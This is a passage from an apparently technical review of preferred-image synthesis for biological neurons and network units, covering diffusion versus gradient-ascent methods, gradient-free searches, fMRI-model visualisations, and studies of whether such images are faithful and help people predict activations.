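Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, ran a similar test in macaque monkeys. They recorded from V4, an area further along the visual pathway whose neurons respond to curves, shapes and textures. Walker and colleagues trained their network on neural responses from the start, whereas Bashivan's group at MIT began with networks that had learned to classify more than a million labelled photographs, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*.

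Bashivan and colleagues synthesised images that pushed the firing of targeted V4 sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also tried to control each site independently in groups of 5 to 40. This is a stricter test than raising the activity of one site, because an image that excites all the neurons in an area would fail it. They describe their control as imperfect but unprecedented.

### Diffusion against gradient blurring

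V4 neurons are harder to model than V1 neurons because their responses depend less directly on the pixels, and attention can shift the part of the visual field they respond to. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) argue that gradient ascent works less well on the more complex models that V4 requires, because it can exploit the quirks of a particular model. Two of them, Sinz and Tolias, also worked on the mouse study.

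They compared two models on recordings from 1,244 macaque V4 neurons. The first, which they call the "Gaussian model" (unrelated to Gaussian blur), takes its features from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and reads each neuron's response from a fixed position in the image. The second, the attention model, learns its features from the recordings alone and can read from a different position for each image. The attention model predicted the neurons' responses to test images 12% better.

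The gradient-ascent baseline optimised greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels. It applied a Gaussian blur to the gradient, took 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 10, and fixed the image norm at 25, which is a root-mean-square value of 0.25 per pixel. The paper's main text gives no blur width and reports that other gradient-ascent set-ups made no major difference.

This baseline blurs only the gradient, which over a long run suppresses fine detail less than blurring the image does. The mouse study used a stronger constraint that combined a shrinking image blur, a gradient filter and an average over four networks. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues also averaged over five networks per model, so the main element missing from their baseline is the image blur.

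Their alternative, energy guided diffusion (EGG), works much like the later EnergyDPS, with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs. Its push towards a higher predicted response always has the same length, set by an "energy scale" of 10 for the ResNet model and 5 for the attention model. (The paper defines the energy as the predicted response itself, which the sampler would then lower. The published code uses the negative of the response, which is correct.)

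The researchers made images for 90 randomly chosen neurons that both models predicted well, and kept the best of three attempts for each method. They then measured the predicted response on networks that had not been used to make the image, which were either newly trained copies of the same model or copies of the other one.

| Model used to make the images | Model used to score them | Gradient ascent | Diffusion | Difference |
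|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ResNet | 11.43 | 11.76 | +3% |
| ResNet | Attention | 5.51 | 6.53 | +19% |
| Attention | Attention | 7.59 | 10.56 | +39% |
| Attention | ResNet | 4.42 | 5.50 | +24% |

The first difference is not statistically significant, but the other three are. The largest gain is for images both generated and evaluated with the attention model, which supports the claim that gradient ascent works poorly on this model. Diffusion images generated with either model also activated the other more strongly.

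Diffusion produced higher scores throughout, but its images did not always keep more of their effect when scored by a different model. When the ResNet model scores the images, those made with the attention model reach 39% of the score of those made with the ResNet model under gradient ascent, and 47% under diffusion. When the attention model scores them, the corresponding figures for images made with the ResNet model are 73% under gradient ascent and 62% under diffusion.

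Diffusion was also faster, averaging 46 seconds per image, compared with 219 seconds for gradient ascent on the same graphics card. Speed matters in these experiments because recordings become unstable and a neuron's preferences can drift between sessions. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues estimate that diffusion would cut the computing time for an earlier V4 study from about 1.25 years on a single card to about 0.25 years.

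The speed advantage depends on the number of steps. The diffusion runs used 50 or 100 steps, compared with 1,000 for gradient ascent, so each diffusion step took at least twice as long as a gradient ascent step. If gradient ascent came close to its final result after 200 steps, the advantage would disappear. The main text gives no scores for shorter runs.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did not show the diffusion images to animals. They used real responses to 48 older images, made by gradient ascent on the ResNet model, but only to check which model predicted those responses better. The expectation that the diffusion images would excite real neurons at least as well is based on the images' scores on other models.

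Agreement between models is weaker evidence than a recording from the neurons. Both models learned from the same V4 data, so they could share errors. The ResNet features and the diffusion model were also trained on ImageNet, which could favour natural-looking images for reasons unrelated to the neurons. The models also disagreed on some basic properties, such as the width of preferred images, which was about 10% smaller on average for the attention model than for the ResNet model. Only a recording could show which width the neurons prefer.

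MACO's principle is another alternative to blur in V4, alongside a learned generator. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) applies it with the amplitudes fixed at their average over 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For V1 neurons, the paper optimises pixels directly. In both cases, it limits the image's norm and shifts the image randomly at each step.

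### Search without a fitted model

Researchers can also run the search on the neuron itself. Each time an animal sees an image, they get a single number, the neuron's firing rate. Estimating a gradient by changing one pixel at a time would take 10,000 presentations for a single step on an image of 100 by 100 pixels, so a practical search needs far fewer variables.

*Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes XDream, a method that searches the codes of a generator from the same family as the one in DGN-AM. XDream starts with 20 random codes, turns them into images and records the neuron's response to each. A genetic algorithm then combines the codes that produced the strongest responses and changes them slightly at random to make 20 new ones. No step requires a gradient or a model of the neuron.

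Xiao and Kreiman report that Ponce and colleagues used XDream in macaques in 2019 and found images that excited neurons more than a large set of natural images did. Xiao and Kreiman themselves tested XDream more systematically on units in artificial networks, treating them as neurons whose connections they could not see. For each unit, they compared XDream's image with the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. One unit in CaffeNet's output layer had an activation of 72.42 for the synthesised image and 40.55 for the best photograph. For the vast majority of units across seven networks, XDream found a "super stimulus", an image that activated the unit more than any of the photographs did.

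In these tests, searching over raw pixels without a learned prior worked poorly for most layers, but did as well as almost any generator for units in CaffeNet's second convolutional layer. This fits the mouse study, in which smoothing without a generator was enough for an early visual area. The tests did not include a smooth but untrained search space, such as a few hundred low-frequency Fourier coefficients, so part of the generators' advantage in higher layers may come from having fewer variables rather than from learned information about objects.

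Because XDream measures the neuron directly, it cannot exploit a model's errors, but it has to deal with noisy responses and limited recording time. A typical run uses 500 generations of 20 images. If each image appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 150-millisecond pause, the run takes about 42 minutes without breaks. Each search also optimises images for one neuron or recording site at a time, whereas a fitted model can supply images for thousands of neurons from a single set of recordings.

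The generator still influences the result. This one is fairly flexible. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) points out that many of its codes produce combinations of contours, colours and textures that do not resemble any object. One way to measure a generator's influence is to search through two generators at once, as *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) did in macaques with BigGAN, which mostly produces objects, and DeePSim, the generator family used by XDream. The same neuron guided both searches, and images from the two appeared in random order, so changes in the animal's alertness or the recording quality affected both equally. The same design could directly compare a blur constraint with a generator.

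### Whole regions of the human brain

The same methods can produce preferred images for whole brain regions. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied them to a model, TRIBE v2, that predicts functional MRI signals at about 20,000 points on the surface of the human cortex. TRIBE v2 takes its input from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, so they repeated each still image as 64 identical frames. Like Fel and colleagues, they avoided learned priors, because a face in the result might come from the image generator rather than from the brain model.

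Instead, they limited the image to the frequencies that fit on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels, and displayed it at 256 by 256. Along rows and columns, this removes all stripes with a period shorter than 8 pixels, although later converting the image to valid brightness values can add a little fine detail. The cut-off is sharp, unlike that of a Gaussian blur. The images were greyscale.

A third constraint penalised the sum of the squares of all Fourier coefficients. Bladon and Bent describe it as a mild safeguard against fine texture, and chose the smallest weight that visibly reduced such texture. As written, though, the penalty applies equally to all frequencies and acts much like L2 decay, so the grid is the only one of these constraints that specifically targets fine detail.

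The program maximised the average prediction for the target region minus the average for the rest of the cortex. Without the second term, images tended to activate many regions at once. The program used the same settings for every region, with 3,000 steps and five random starts.

From V1 to V4, the patterns became larger and more organised. Images for V1 showed dense fields of small edges, while those for V4 contained curves about two to three times as large. This matches what neuroscientists know about these areas. But images for V1 and V2 were sometimes indistinguishable, and the predictions separate the areas less clearly than the images do. The V3 image raised the prediction to 0.251 for V4 but only to 0.179 for V3, and the V2 image activated V1 slightly more than V2.

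The images for MT, a motion area, had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the program optimised only still images. Those for the fusiform face area, which responds preferentially to faces, contained eyes, noses and jaw outlines. For an area that responds to scenes, the program produced a set of straight lines that Bladon and Bent did not consider recognisable as a scene.

The best synthesised image for the face area raised its predicted activity to 0.339. A photograph of a face reached 0.080 and a line drawing 0.039, while random noise averaged −0.020. The synthesised image thus had about four times the effect of the photograph, but the exact ratio means little because it depends on the baseline. TRIBE v2's predictions are relative to an average level of activity, and the ratio is 3.6 if measured from the noise level instead. Only one photograph was tested, so a search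 through many faces might have found one with a much stronger effect.

Bladon and Bent interpret the synthesised image as an adversarial super-stimulus. On this reading, gradient ascent has found a combination of patterns, outside the range of natural images, that activates the model's face-related features more strongly than faces do, and the image is not four times as face-like as a real face. Two observations support this interpretation. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like of the five. When they allowed colour, the activation hardly changed, at 0.343, but the face gained a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture. They attribute part of that activation to the texture and therefore prefer the greyscale image.

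An image that produces a stronger response than photographs is not necessarily adversarial. The preferred images for mouse V1 and macaque V4 also produced stronger responses, and recordings confirmed that the neurons responded to them. The face-area image could be a genuine super-stimulus for the brain, an error of the model, or a mixture of both. Bladon and Bent have not shown their images to people, and they list this among the next steps needed to make claims about the cortex and not only about TRIBE v2.

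## Whether the images are faithful and help people

Recordings can show whether a preferred image excites a biological neuron. In an artificial network, the program calculates a unit's activation exactly, but an image that produces a high activation is not necessarily faithful. A faithful image shows what the unit responds to when the network processes ordinary photographs. Even a faithful image may not help people much in predicting how the unit will respond to a new photograph.

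### The faithfulness objection

Researchers usually choose a regulariser because they like the images it produces. A post on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems describes this as a second round of optimisation, in which researchers adjust the program that changes the pixels to raise the activation, and keep the adjustments that make its images easier to understand. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, chose the settings for the 2015 blur method by looking through the results of 300 random combinations. Legible images are weak evidence that a network has learned legible features, because the researchers would have rejected settings that made the images illegible.

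The post compares this with the difference between exploratory and confirmatory analysis in psychology. A psychologist who tries many analyses and reports the one with the clearest result has explored the data but has not tested a hypothesis. Someone who wants to test whether a network's units are interpretable should likewise fix the blur width and other settings before seeing any images. Common practice is the opposite. Bladon and Bent, for example, recommend running the optimisation several times and choosing a representative image by inspection instead of by activation. This gives clearer pictures but adds another round of selection for legibility.

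The objection applies especially to blur because blur suppresses fine detail. If a network uses that detail to classify photographs, a blurred preferred image leaves out part of what the network has learned.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that patterns too faint for people to notice can help to identify an object. They changed photographs very slightly so that a classifier assigned each one to another, randomly chosen class, then labelled each photograph as that class. A picture that people would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, and it did much better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The faint changes were the only reliable link between the training pictures and their labels, so the changes in pictures labelled "cat"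 must have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats.

This shows that networks can use imperceptible patterns, but not that the noise in an unconstrained preferred image consists of them. Some of that noise comes from strided convolutions, and a pattern can be imperceptible because it is faint, even if it is broad. To check a particular unit, one could blur the photographs that activate it most and measure the activation again. A large drop would suggest that the unit needs detail that a blur constraint suppresses, although blurred photographs are unusual inputs for most classifiers.

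The post also replies to the objection. A unit may respond to several things, and a regularised image shows the one that people can understand most easily. If a unit responds both to dogs' snouts and to a faint texture, a blurred picture of a snout is incomplete but not false, and it would help someone predict the unit's response to most photographs of dogs. The reply is less convincing when a unit responds mainly to fine detail.

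### High-low frequency detectors

InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) has one such group of units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 units in layer mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. Each unit responds most strongly to a particular direction of this change, and together they cover all directions.

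Photographs that activate one of these units include a hummingbird's head feathers in front of a blurred background and a microphone's metal grille. The change does not have to follow an object's outline. For example, the same unit responds to watermark text.

Blur would weaken the fine half of the preferred pattern. Suppose the fine side has stripes with a period of 4 pixels, the coarse side has stripes with a period of 32 pixels, and the gradient is equally strong on both sides. After a long run with an image blur of width 1 at every step, the fine stripes would be less than 1% as strong as the coarse ones. The picture would show soft stripes next to an almost empty area. A viewer could easily conclude that the unit responds to the edge of a soft pattern, and miss the fine texture.

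Other regularisers would do less damage. Blurring only the gradient would leave the fine stripes at about 30% of the strength of the coarse ones. An image blur that shrinks almost to nothing would let the last steps of the run restore the texture. MACO could concentrate its fixed amount of fine detail on the correct side.

Schubert and colleagues give a causal argument for trusting preferred images. The search starts from random noise, so any pixel that changed must have done so because the change raised the activation. Strictly, this holds only for unconstrained ascent, because a blur also changes pixels, whether or not this affects the unit's activation.

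Besides making this argument, they made simple test images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. A tuning curve plots a unit's activation against one of these properties. Making these images involves no optimisation, so no regulariser can bias them. The curves confirmed that each unit responds to a limited range of directions.

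The network's weights supported the same interpretation. The strongest connections from an earlier layer came from two clusters of units, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. Each detector combined the two clusters in a different spatial arrangement.

Schubert and colleagues also traced the detectors' connections to the next layer. Of the 20 units most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries, especially between objects. The network therefore uses the contrast between fine and coarse detail to help find where one object ends and another begins. Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all about 30% of the way through the network.

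Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, automate a similar check for verbal descriptions of units. They propose descriptions based on the photographs that activate a unit most, give each one to an image generator as a prompt, and measure how often the new images activate the unit strongly. For one unit in ResNet-18, they proposed "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so only the coat description passed. The same procedure could test a description based on a blurred preferred image. It works best for things a generator can draw from a short prompt, so tuning curves are probably better suited to a preference such as fine stripes on the left.

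### Preferred images and photographs inside a network

A preferred image may also mislead for reasons other than blur. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether a network processes preferred images the same way it processes photographs.

The researchers first altered networks on purpose. The images that appear during activation maximisation are easy to distinguish from photographs, so a network can respond to the two differently. The researchers used this to make the preferred images of an InceptionV1 network show arbitrary patterns, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same preferred image without changing the network's accuracy.

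These networks were built deliberately, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme. But an outside auditor cannot rely on preferred images alone if the owner might have altered the network.

The researchers then tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They took preferred images for its class units, made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, and recorded the activations that these images produced in every layer. If a preferred image for "cat" works like a photograph of a cat, it should activate many of the same units along the way. Let $S_{\text{pref}}$ be the average correlation between the activations for a preferred image and those for photographs of the same class. The researchers compared it with the correlations between two photographs of the same class, $S_{\text{same}}$, and of different classes, $S_{\text{diff}}$:

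$$\frac{S_{\text{pref}} - S_{\text{diff}}}{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the preferred image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that preferred images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

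That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports. All photographs share general properties, such as natural colours and lighting, that raise both $S_{\text{same}}$ and $S_{\text{diff}}$. A preferred image may lack these properties and still contain features specific to its class. The two effects could cancel and give a score near 0. Even so, the test shows that an image can activate a class unit very strongly while producing quite different activations in earlier layers.

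The published test does not include blurred images. The researchers recommend the test for every new visualisation method, and it would be useful for comparing blur with other regularisers because it needs no human judgement of quality. They also advise using preferred images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could learn from preferred images in principle. Suppose a unit's activation $f(x)$ always lies between 0 and 1, and someone knows only which images give the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are. They could predict the midpoint, $(f_{\max}+f_{\min})/2$, for every image and never be wrong by more than half the difference between those two activations.

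The researchers prove that no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. Whatever the method and whatever the unit, there is another possible unit $f'$ with the same extreme images and activations, for which the prediction $\hat f$ satisfies

$$\max_x |f'(x)-\hat f(x)| \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The result holds for neural networks in general and for networks trained to fit data. For these networks, preferred images cannot even guarantee a correct answer on whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

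A very simple unit shows why. Take an image with only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and compare the units

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad f'(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

The functions $f$ and $f'$ have the same preferred image, two white pixels, which gives an activation of 1. Both are at their minimum, 0, when the two pixels are black. But if only the first pixel is white, $f$ is 0.9 and $f'$ is 0.1. The preferred image shows which pixels matter but not how much each one matters.

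When the image has a single pixel, a linear unit's activation follows a straight line, so its two extremes determine it. Such a unit and a constant function are the only cases in the paper where preferred images are always enough for exact predictions. Knowing a limit on how quickly the activation can change between images also helps, but only if the limit is low.

A blur penalty does not avoid the problem, since the search still returns a few isolated images. But the theorem concerns the worst case over all possible units and inputs, including images unlike any photograph. People usually want to know how a trained unit responds to photographs. A method without a guarantee may still help with that, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

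### Predicting a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict channel activations in InceptionV1. In each trial, participants saw one photograph that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the strong one. They were also shown nine reference images with high activations and nine with low ones, which were either synthetic images or photographs. Participants in a control condition had no references.

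Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them unfamiliar with these networks, and covered 80 channels, including 20 from the first. It also varied the number of reference images.

The test photographs came from the two extremes of each channel's activations. This makes the task as easy as possible, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

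Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a harder task, which Fel and colleagues later adapted for their study of MACO. The task tested the claim that a preferred image isolates the cause of an activation. If it does, it should help people predict how the activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. Participants chose between two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. The experiment used 18 channels and five conditions, with 50 people recruited online for each condition.

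Guessing would give 50% in either task.

| Task and references | Synthetic images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 9 strong and 9 weak references (first experiment) | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Two photographs, 9 strong and 9 weak references (second experiment) | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Two photographs, 1 strong reference | 64% | 73% | not tested |
| One photograph with different parts covered, 9 strong references | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

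Synthetic images helped in both tasks, but ordinary photographs helped more when people had to choose between two photographs. Participants were also more confident with photographs and, in the first experiment, gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In the second experiment, experts did no better than other people.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the participants had to judge other photographs, perhaps with similar objects or backgrounds. Borowski and colleagues respond that people mostly want to understand how networks process natural images. This is a good reason to use photographs in the test, but an advantage on that test does not show that photographs better reveal what causes an activation.

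The task with covered squares tested that point more directly. Synthetic images had no clear advantage over photographs in this task, and both improved accuracy by only about 7 percentage points over the condition without references. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, was right 63% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no evidence that preferred images give people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives.

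The increase from 60% to 67% is an estimated benefit of 0.30 in log-odds. This is almost the same as the estimate of about 0.26 for Fourier images in the MACO study, which was not statistically significant. Both studies suggest a small benefit, and their results are closer than the significance tests alone would indicate.

Both 2020–21 studies used the method and settings of *Feature Visualization*, which combine a Fourier parametrisation with random transformations. Neither tested images made with a blur constraint. Zimmermann and colleagues called one of their five conditions "Blur", but it used photographs. They blurred all of each photograph except the square region that mattered most to the channel, to direct attention to that region. Participants did about as well with these photographs as with ordinary ones.

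The results for Fourier images may not apply to blurred ones. A blurred image might make an object's overall shape easier to recognise, or it might remove the texture that a participant needs for the comparison. The study by Zimmermann and colleagues would be fairly easy to extend, because each participant saw only one kind of reference image. Researchers could recruit a new group to view blur-regularised images and compare that group's accuracy with the existing results.

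Borowski and colleagues also found that synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When they stopped the optimisation as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs, the resulting images had weak colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*VITAL* (2025) introduces a method that makes the activations inside the network more like those for real images. In its study of 58 people, participants rated how well an image matched a given word, rated how well images for an inner unit matched photographs that activate it, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best on these tasks and on a multiple-choice test. However, ratings and descriptions measure whether an image is recognisable, which does not necessarily mean that it helps people predict a unit's response to new photographs.

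*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the MACO study again and suggests repeating it with meaningful combinations of units instead of single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested such combinations, using sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers.

They first examined the older task, in which people choose between two photographs. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which contain little information about the unit. Participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT, above the expected 50%. Participants could still use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the two photographs.

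The same strategy may explain some of the success in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues. Their condition without references does not rule this out, because it also removed the weak references. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is better supported, since it also appeared when participants saw only strong references.

Subtracting the baseline can also change which of two networks ranks higher. In an earlier study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the ViT. After Colin and colleagues subtracted the baselines, the ViT was ahead, 27 points to 23. Future comparisons between blur and other regularisers should therefore include a similar control for each network.

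In their own tests, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two options with a clicking task. Participants saw a MACO image and nine photographs with heatmaps showing where the feature was active, then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected it to be active. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a network trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer networks of similar size trained in other ways. Other participants described the features in words and rated their confidence.

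All participants saw the MACO image together with the photographs and heatmaps, so the results do not show how much that image contributed. Confidence was a poor guide to understanding. Participants were most confident about features from DINOv2, one of the newer networks, although its score for locating features was the lowest of the six.
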